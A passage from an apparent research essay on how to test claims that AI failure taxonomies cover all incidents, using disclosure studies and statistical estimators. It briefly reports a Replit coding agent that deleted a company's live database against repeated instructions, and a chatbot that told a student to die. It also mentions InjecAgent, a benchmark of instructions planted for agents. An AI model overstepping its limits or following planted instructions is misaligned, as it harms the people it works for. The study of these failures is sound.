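The other two domains make up most of the developers' mentions. Discrimination and toxic content account for 44% of mentions but 27% of incidents, and system failures and limitations account for 37% of mentions but 24% of incidents.

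All three sources have entries in all seven domains, so a crosswalk at this level would show no gaps. The sources differ in emphasis, most sharply on malicious use, which accounts for more than 20% of the incidents but only 4% of the developers' mentions. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on human behaviour that is hard for researchers to foresee and even harder for developers. A developer may also see no reason to discuss fraud in the model card for, say, a model that sorts customer reviews.

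Some of the smaller gaps may come from the method, because GPT-4o labelled the incidents while people labelled the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the researchers' risks as a check, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. Its most common error was to put a risk under malicious use when people had put it elsewhere, which happened with 32 of the repository's 967 risks, or about 3%. That error could account for part of the gap between 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents, but not for the gap between 4% and 22%.

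News reports tend to miss slow harms, so the low share of socioeconomic harm among incidents does not show that researchers exaggerate such harm. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking. The incident record cannot yet show whether the researchers are right, and the similar argument for trusting security experts on memory poisoning has the same weakness.

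### From 93% to 2% with the same incidents

The result of a check can depend more on how close a match the researcher requires than on anything in the document. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for AI incidents in the reports that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Of 1,389 incidents in the AIID from 2019 to 2026, they linked 307 to 21 listed companies, then searched each company's filings for the 12 months after the incident.

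They graded the closest match they found for each incident. The table adds up their grades from the loosest standard to the strictest. The examples are invented and all concern a company whose chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm.

| What counts as a match | Example of a passage that is just enough | Incidents | Share of 307 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same kind of technology or the same kind of harm | "Our chatbots may give inaccurate answers" | 285 | 93% |
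| The same kind of technology and the same kind of harm | "Our chatbots could harm young users" | 91 | 30% |
| The event or a legal consequence of it | "A family has sued us over our chatbot" | 7 | 2.3% |
| The event itself | A description of what the chatbot did | 4 | 1.3% |

All four rows use the same incidents and filings, so a company lawyer could cite 93% and a critic 2.3% without either making an arithmetic error.

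The right row depends on the question. Chincholikar and Chawla asked whether an investor could learn from the filings that an incident had happened, so they treat 2.3% as the main result and call the remaining 97.7% the disclosure shadow. The 93% or the 30% would suit someone asking whether companies had recognised a type of risk. But the loosest standard is very easy to meet, because a general sentence about chatbots would match every incident that involved one. Most matches turned out to be of this general kind, so Chincholikar and Chawla added the 30% standard after they had set their analysis plan.

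The figure stayed low across different search periods, samples and ways of assigning incidents to companies, with the share in the shadow between 92.5% and 99%. To check whether their keyword searches had missed anything, Chincholikar and Chawla read the complete filings for 40 incidents in the shadow and found no disclosure of the event or its legal consequences. With a sample of 40, the true rate of missed disclosures could still be as high as 7%, which would raise the 2.3% to about 9%.

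None of this shows that the companies broke the law. They have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot failure seldom matters to the finances of a company the size of Alphabet. The incidents that did appear in the filings tended to be expensive or involve regulators or courts. Zillow, a property company, reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million in connection with Cruise, its self-driving car business.

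### Half of 1,901 incidents

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used a larger sample and also looked at what companies had disclosed before each incident. They combined the AIID, AIAAIC and OECD collections and merged duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents since 2016. For 1,901 of these, a company involved had filed reports with the SEC both before and after the incident. They used language models to assign each incident, and each passage about AI risk in the filings, to one of the MIT repository's 24 subdomains. They counted an incident as missed if neither the filings in force at the time nor those made immediately afterwards mentioned its subdomain.

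By that standard, companies missed 950 incidents, or 50%. They mentioned the relevant subdomain both before and after 845 incidents, only after 99, and only before 7. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings had a passage matching the chatbot incident but none matching the harm to the news sites.

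Companies disclosed the subdomain for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of reliable news. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm in their filings when somebody can make them pay for it. They inferred this from the pattern and did not observe the costs.

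They also repeated the match at two coarser levels and checked a sample by hand, which allows a comparison with the smaller study.

| What counts as a match | 307 incidents | 1,901 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Any related language, or any AI harm at all | 93% | 74% |
| Same domain, out of 7 | – | 58% |
| Same subdomain, out of 24 | – | 50% |
| Same kind of harm from the same kind of system | 30% | about 22% |
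| The company reported the event or its consequence | 2.3% | 1.7% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the two teams defined their standards differently. The 22% is extrapolated from a sample. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models reread the passages for 94 of the 845 incidents whose risks companies had disclosed both before and after they happened. Each model rated 89 of the passages as describing the harm, but one rated only 46 as concerning the same kind of system. The rest were matched on sentences such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed", which was paired with an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Applying the share of 46 in 94 to all 845 incidents gives about 22% of 1,901.

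The gap between 93% and 74% at the loosest level arises at least partly because a quarter of the 1,901 incidents involved companies whose filings disclosed no AI harm, while the smaller study covers only 21 companies, mostly large technology firms.

Coarser classes can also hide a particular blind spot. With 24 subdomains, companies missed 98% of the harms to society. With seven domains they missed 58%, although their disclosures were the same, because one domain groups damage to the information ecosystem with false answers from chatbots, which many companies warn about. A framework would likewise appear to cover a class that had no control if its author merged that class with a neighbouring one that had a control.

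### How much of a match is luck

A company that mentions many risks will match many incidents even if it has not considered which risks it faces. To test for this, Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the subdomains among each company's incidents within each year, 1,000 times. After shuffling, companies had disclosed the subdomain beforehand for 45% of incidents, the same share as in the real data. The overall share is therefore no evidence that companies foresaw their later failures.

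The shuffling did not reproduce the split between kinds of harm. By chance, companies would have disclosed 54% of the system failures and 29% of the harms to society beforehand, but they actually disclosed 62% and 1%. The neglect of harms to society is therefore a real pattern, while the 45% on its own could result from long lists. Coverage figures would be easier to judge alongside such a comparison, but none of the authors who reported perfect scores for their own categories provided one.

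The share of incidents that companies missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies seem to have added widely discussed risks rather than learned from their own incidents. Companies began to disclose a new risk subdomain 972 times, and only 6% of these disclosures followed an incident of the same kind at that company in the previous 12 months. Most came in a wave after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

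The labels in this study are more reliable than most. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model, Claude Opus 5.5, agreed with a human coder at a kappa of 0.92. A second model recoded a tenth of the incidents and agreed with the main model at a kappa of 0.88–0.90 on the subdomain. The comparison with the human coder is more informative because both models come from Anthropic and may label incidents in similar ways.

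The choice of incidents is a larger source of uncertainty. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company that files with the SEC. Malicious use makes up 43% of the whole collection but only 8% of the matched sample, largely because the records often don't name a company behind a scam or deepfake. System failures and limitations make up 13% of the collection and 30% of the sample. The 50% figure therefore comes from a sample with few scams and many malfunctions, and companies disclose malfunctions most readily. Of all 9,001 incidents, 951, or about 11%, had a matching disclosure.

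## Estimating what is missing and designing a fair test

Every check so far used incidents that someone had already recorded. Ecologists and doctors have formulas for estimating how much a sample has missed, and some of these apply to coverage claims. The formulas are easy to calculate, but they depend on conditions that AI incident records seldom meet.

### When nothing fails to fit

An author who sorts $n$ incidents and finds none outside the framework's classes may simply have been lucky. If the true misfit rate is $p$ and the incidents are independent, the chance of seeing no misfit is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the rule of three:

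$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ cases without a misfit, the 95% upper bound on the misfit rate is about $3/n$. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

The 343-class AI Failure Periodic Table reported no misses in 2,777 chunks of text. If the chunks are independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/2,777, or about 0.1%. But the chunks came from only 29 documents, and chunks from the same document share a subject and an author. If only the documents are independent, the bound is 3/29, so up to about 10% of similar documents could contain a failure that the table lacks.

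An estimate can be much less certain when many records share a source. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 public records of failures and security weaknesses in AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm and not just a demonstration. Treating the records as independent gives a 95% interval of 20–29% for that share. Resampling whole websites instead of single records widened the interval to 15–38%, about what 50 independent records would give. One website had supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved real harm.

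The rule of three also assumes that reviewers notice every misfit. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a drug's side effects when they report none. If reviewers spot only half of the misfits, the bound doubles to $6/n$, and if they spot none, the bound is worthless. The baseline classifier in the OWASP study could not place an incident outside the list, so it would have reported no misfits among 1,200 incidents, giving a bound of 0.25%. The human reviewer placed 38% of the same incidents outside the list.

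### Classes with a single member

Good–Turing estimation uses the rare classes in a sample to estimate how many cases belong to classes that nobody has seen yet. According to Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good developed it for codebreaking in the Second World War. Turing never published the theory but allowed Good to do so. If $f_1$ is the number of classes with exactly one member, then

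$$\text{chance that the next case belongs to an unseen class} \approx \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Good reasoned that if the next incident belongs to a new class, it will be the only member of that class in the enlarged sample. The order in which incidents arrive doesn't matter, so the last one is as likely as any other to be the only member of its class. The share of such incidents in the sample is therefore a fair estimate of the chance that the next one belongs to a new class.

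If 12 of 1,000 incidents are each the only member of their class, about 1.2% of new incidents should fall in unseen classes, or six of the next 500. Whether this undermines a coverage claim depends on where the 1,000 came from. If they are a random sample from a record of 10,000, about 108 of the other 9,000 documented incidents belong to classes the author has never seen. If the author built the framework from the sample alone, a claim to cover all documented failure classes is then almost certainly false. If the 1,000 are the whole record, the estimate concerns failures that nobody has documented yet, which fall outside the claim.

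Chao1, a formula from ecology, estimates the number of unseen classes instead of their share of incidents. If $f_2$ is the number of classes with exactly two members, the minimum number of missing classes is

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}$$

*A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) explains where the formula for the number of unseen classes, $f_0$, comes from. It uses the number of classes seen once, $f_1$, and twice, $f_2$. If every class is equally common and turns up $\lambda$ times on average, a Poisson distribution gives the expected ratios $f_1/f_0 = \lambda$ and $f_2/f_1 = \lambda/2$. Combining them gives $f_0 = f_1^2/(2f_2)$. In real data some classes are much rarer than others, so the true number of unseen classes is usually higher. *Saved in translation?*, which applies the formula to medieval French and Dutch literature,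 treats the result as a minimum, arguing that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate best guess.

If 12 classes have one member each and 6 have two, the formula gives at least 144/12 = 12 missing classes. If the author has found 60 classes, there are at least 72, and the list contains no more than 83% of them. Yet those 60 classes would cover about 98.8% of new incidents, because the missing ones are rare. An author could quote either figure, but neither accounts for severity, and a class that makes up one incident in a thousand may include the worst ones.

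In Schmitz and Rahmann's simulations, Chao1 and several similar formulas gave extreme underestimates when the sample held only 1–5% of the population. Nobody knows what share of AI failures the databases hold, but it is probably small because failures pass through filters before they become database entries.

Both formulas also depend heavily on an accurate count of singletons (classes with one member). In genetics, a machine that misreads a DNA sequence can create a species that does not exist, and Chiu and Chao report that singletons can make up more than 60% of the species in a sample. A rater who gives one incident an odd label can create a false class in the same way. Chiu and Chao discard the observed singleton count and estimate it from the classes with two, three and four members. If there are 6, 4 and 3 of those, their method gives about 8 singletons, which suggests that about 4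 of the observed 12 are labelling mistakes. The estimated share of new incidents in unseen classes then falls to 0.8%, and the minimum number of missing classes to about 5.

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and push every odd incident into a large class. The singletons then disappear, and both formulas wrongly estimate that no classes are missing. The formulas therefore work only if raters can create new classes, as GMF's annotators can, rather than only choose from a fixed list.

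### Two lists of the same incidents

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Epidemiologists apply the same method, capture–recapture, to overlapping lists of patients. If one database has 400 incidents, another has 500, and they share 100, then the first contains a fifth of the incidents in the second. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, the total is

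$$\frac{400 \times 500}{100} = 2{,}000$$

The two databases hold 800 different incidents between them, so about 1,200 are in neither.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which combined two sets of French medical records, lists the strict conditions for such an estimate. Both sources must use the same case definition and cover the same period and place. The population must not change during the study, every case must be equally likely to appear, and the researchers must match the duplicates correctly. The sources must also be independent. AI incident databases fail most of these conditions. For instance, their definitions differ, and the OECD monitor can split one event into several entries. A researcher who overlooked 20 of the 100 shared incidents would estimate a total of 2,500.

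Lack of independence between databases usually makes the estimate too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources. Suppose the true total is 4,000. A database of 400 incidents and an independent one of 500 would share about 50. If they share 100 because both rely on the same English-language newspapers, the formula gives 400 × 500 / 100 = 2,000, half the true total.

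Copying between databases has a similar effect. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied lists of drug users in which one service refers people to another. They compare this to setting aside some fish from one catch and counting them again in the next. In a simulated population of 200,000 with such referrals, the model that assumed the lists were independent estimated 154,400, with a 95% interval of 153,700 to 155,100. The interval was narrow because the sample was large, but it missed the true figure by about 45,000. The incidents that the AI Incident Database took from AIAAIC are referrals in this sense. Researchers could discount them if both databases record where each entry came from, but that does not help when an editor at each database reads the same article in The Guardian.

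Adding more lists does not necessarily solve the problem. Jones and colleagues also estimated the number of problem drug users in England from treatment, arrest and probation lists that named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. When prison records were added, the best-fitting model gave an estimate of 1,614,000. Experts rejected the 927,000 estimate because it conflicted with evidence from surveys and drug-related deaths. Researchers who estimate the number of AI incidents seldom have comparable outside evidence to reject a bad model.

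Even if the databases are independent, the estimated total can be wrong because some kinds of incident are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose there are 100 car crashes and 1,000 unfair credit refusals, and each of two databases records 80% of the crashes and 2% of the refusals. Each has 100 entries, and they share about 64, nearly all of them crashes. The formula then gives a total of about 155 instead of 1,100. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) partly avoids this problem by estimating the number of unrecorded incidents separately for each group. If a researcher did the same here, the crash estimate would be right, but the two databases would probably share no credit refusals. The formula would then give no estimate for refusals, which is less misleading than a total of 155.

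### The same incidents, sorted differently

All these estimates also depend on how the boundaries between failure classes are drawn. The table shows Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates for the same 1,000 incidents, sorted in three ways.

| How the rater groups the incidents | Classes with one member | Classes with two members | Share of new incidents in unseen classes | Missing classes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
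| As in the example above | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Merges six single-member classes into three pairs | 6 | 9 | 0.6% | 2 |
| Splits four of the pairs into single-member classes | 20 | 2 | 2.0% | 100 |

Immunologists have the same difficulty when they group immune cells into families. Pelissier, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, compared three grouping methods on the same data. The narrowest tended to split one family into several, which inflated the measures of diversity. They warn against comparing samples grouped by different methods, but found that the measures varied between samples in a similar way under all three. For AI failures, this suggests that a rise or fall under one frozen taxonomy may be meaningful even if the level is not.

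Merging classes also affects the rule of three. A broad class absorbs cases that would otherwise be misfits, so the author can make the bound as low as they like. Capture–recapture depends on what counts as one incident. If both databases merged repeated crashes into single entries, their sizes might fall from 400 and 500 to 300 and 400, and the overlap from 100 to 80. The estimated total would then drop from 2,000 to 1,500, even though the number of crashes had not changed.

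All four estimates also assume that unseen cases come from the same mix as those in the sample, and new technology changes that mix. The Agent Incident Registry has one record from 2022 and 486 from the four years since, so nobody could have estimated today's agent failures from the incidents of 2022. Even a modest change in the mix matters. If a tenth of next year's incidents involve a new kind of system, and a third of those need a new class, then about 4.4% of that year's incidents will fall in unseen classes instead of 1.2%.

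Some failures have almost no chance of entering any record. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that the most neglected failures look like normal operation, span several components, build up slowly, and weaken the people and procedures that would catch them. Such failures don't appear as singletons or in the overlap between two databases, so none of the formulas can detect them. For harms that are too private or too widespread for incident reports, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems.

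### How safety engineers argue that they have looked hard enough

Engineers who build aircraft or chemical plants also can't prove they have thought of every hazard. They search in a structured way and then argue that the search was adequate.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a list of a system's parts. For each part, a team asks how it could fail, how likely that is, what would follow, how bad that would be and whether anyone would notice. One part of the Air Canada chatbot is the text of its replies, which can go out of date. A team that listed this failure would probably ask who checks the replies against the current policy, and how often.

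System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from losses that people want to avoid and a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, the team asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe to omit it, carry it out, do it at the wrong time, stop it too early, or continue it too long. Here is how the questions might apply when the chatbot explains the bereavement fare.

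| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The chatbot doesn't explain the fare | The passenger pays full price without learning about the discount |
| It explains the fare wrongly | The passenger applies after travelling and the airline refuses, as happened to Jake Moffatt |
| It explains the fare too late | The correct rule arrives after the passenger has flown |
| It stops too early | The reply describes the discount but leaves out the deadline |

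The second method suits failures in which every part works. If the chatbot matched keywords to scripts, it may have done what its programmers intended, and the policy page was correct. The harm came from the conflict between the two. Kasneci and Kasneci likewise argue that AI accidents in general come from interactions between technical, human and organisational parts rather than from a single broken component.

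Both methods are exhaustive only for the list or diagram the team made. A team can confirm that it asked every question about every part, but if the diagram leaves out the employee who updates the chatbot's replies, nobody will ask about that employee. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is limited in the same way to the written requirements.

For this reason, engineers often put the result into a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A good safety case lists the methods the team used to find hazards, the people who took part, the past accidents they checked against and the events that would make them look again. It can be convincing without a claim that the list of hazards is complete, and an independent reviewer can challenge each step. Kasneci and Kasneci want safety cases for AI systems with persistent memory to include results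 from long use under realistic conditions, since a single test can miss a problem that builds up over many sessions.

Teams can also measure how much a method misses by testing it on defects they already know about, as Kwon did with two AI review methods. A record of real failures can serve the same purpose. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests of whether an AI agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads. The tests correspond to three of the registry's twelve kinds of system or component, and every test involves an attacker. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions not to change anything. InjecAgent is a sound test of planted instructions, but a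 team that used it as its only search for hazards would have missed all 92 of these failures.

Without such a record, two teams can analyse the same system separately and compare lists. If one finds 60 hazards, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the capture–recapture estimate is 100 in all. The teams have found 80 between them, which leaves an estimated 20 missing. The number missing is probably higher, because engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

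### A fair test of a coverage claim

A framework's author could borrow from all these fields. The following test needs about 250 short texts, two people to read them, and a separate panel to judge the controls.

1. **Freeze the framework.** Publish the class definitions, the control for each class, the rules for what counts as an AI system and as an incident, and the date. State that "other" counts as a miss.
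2. **Sample later incidents.** Draw 200 at random from those that several sources recorded after that date. Merge duplicates, and limit how many come from one website or one chain of events.
3. **Label them blind.** Two people who had no part in the framework label every incident separately, without seeing the author's labels or each other's. They can answer "none of these" or "too little information".
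4. **Add unrelated texts.** Mix in 50 texts that should fit no class, and don't tell the raters which they are.
5. **Set the failure threshold first.** Publish the number of misfits that would count as failure before anyone opens the sample.
6. **Judge the controls.** A separate panel decides whether each control would have worked, using a published scoring rule.
7. **Date the result.** State which period and sources it covers and when it expires.

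The test needs several sources because each has gaps. The Agent Incident Registry leaves out deepfakes and biased eligibility decisions. A test on companies that file reports with the US market regulator would omit most private companies, although Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet. If the test uses incidents that happened after the framework was written, its author can't have fitted the classes to them. But when an incident doesn't fit any class, the assessor has to search older records for a similar case to see whether that kind of failure was already documented.

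Blind labelling matters because people are easily influenced by labels they can see. A second reviewer checked all 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry with the existing labels in view, so Kumar and colleagues rightly declined to report an agreement figure. They also show that a full mapping can mean little. Each of the 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list for agents is matched to at least one of its ten risks, but 175 are matched only by a set of written rules, and they warn that this coverage is not independent validation. When the registry's records are classified by what triggered the failure, 23% fall under "other".

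When raters disagree about whether an incident fits, the author can publish the result both ways. Kumar and colleagues did this for cases where it was debatable whether the AI agent itself had acted. By their own labels, 33% of agent-caused records involved real harm. The share was 27% or 42% depending on which way they resolved all the doubtful cases. The author should also report kappa with such a range.

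The sample size should depend on the claim being tested. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, a reporting guideline for medical research, recommends that researchers explain how they chose theirs. One of its examples is a Swedish study whose researchers expected preventable harm in about 5% of hospital admissions and calculated that 2,000 records would measure it to within one percentage point. A test of whether at least 95% of incidents fit a framework can be smaller. If the test uses 200 independent incidents and allows at most four misfits, a framework that misses 5% of incidents would pass only 2.6% of the time, and one that misses 1% would pass 95% of the time. A test of 60 incidents with no misfits allowed would give the same 5% bound, but a framework that misses 1% would fail it 45% of the time.

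The unrelated texts show how readily the raters find a fit. They could include product announcements and ordinary software failures, such as a bank's website crashing. Suppose the raters assign a class to 15 of the 50 (30%) and to 180 of the 200 real incidents (90%). If they also force 30% of the real misfits into a class, the true share $x$ that fits satisfies

$$x + 0.3(1 - x) = 0.9$$

so $x$ is about 86%. Even this is probably generous, since a real AI failure that fits no class looks more like the classes than a product announcement does. Running a rival taxonomy, or a deliberately poor one, on the same sample would add a useful comparison.

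Judging the controls is the hardest step because the facts are often missing. In 390 of the 487 registry records, the public sources don't show how any safeguard performed. If the panel decided that the framework's control would have worked in 60 of the other 97, the author could report 62%, but the figure for all 487 could be anywhere from 12% to 92%, and the report should give that range. The scoring rule also needs to settle awkward cases in advance, such as detection that comes too late to prevent the loss, as with Air Canada. A company that can replay the incident on a test copy of its system, with the control switched on, will learn more than a panel can.

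### Findings that would refute the claim

Some test results would refute the original claim, some would support a weaker version, and others would show only that the test was inadequate.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| An incident recorded before the freeze is within the published scope, and the raters agree that it fits no class | The claim is false |
| A later incident fits no class, and the older records contain a similar one | The claim was already false when the author made it |
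| A later incident fits no class, and the older records contain nothing similar | The claim may have been true then but is now out of date |
| A class has no control, or the named control does not exist | The framework names that class but does nothing about it |
| A control was running as specified and the harm happened anyway | The framework does not cover the class if "covers" means "always prevents"; the control may still reduce the harm |
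| The raters agree little more than chance about which incidents fit | The class definitions are too vague to test |
| The raters put most of the unrelated texts in a class | The fits are not evidence |
| There are one to four misfits among the 200 incidents | The universal claim fails if any of them matches an older case; "at least 95% of incidents from these sources in this period fit a class" survives |
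| All 200 incidents fit | The misfit rate for these sources and this period is probably below 1.5% |

Even the last result would support a claim only about the link from incident to class, and only for the named sources and dates. An author who also wanted to claim that half of the incidents were preventable would need the panel's judgements, including the range due to missing facts.

The result needs an expiry date because the incidents keep changing. An author could draw 60 more every six months and repeat the full test if more than a set number fail to fit, or sooner if the framework changes or a new kind of system comes into wide use. Of the 44 AI risk and safety practitioners whom Mengesha and colleagues surveyed, 42 said they would use published figures on incident trends if they could trust them. Trust would require reproducible methods, clear rules for what is included, open acknowledgement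 of gaps, and consistency over time. The sorting part of the test is manageable, since 250 texts at ten minutes each would take each rater about 42 hours.
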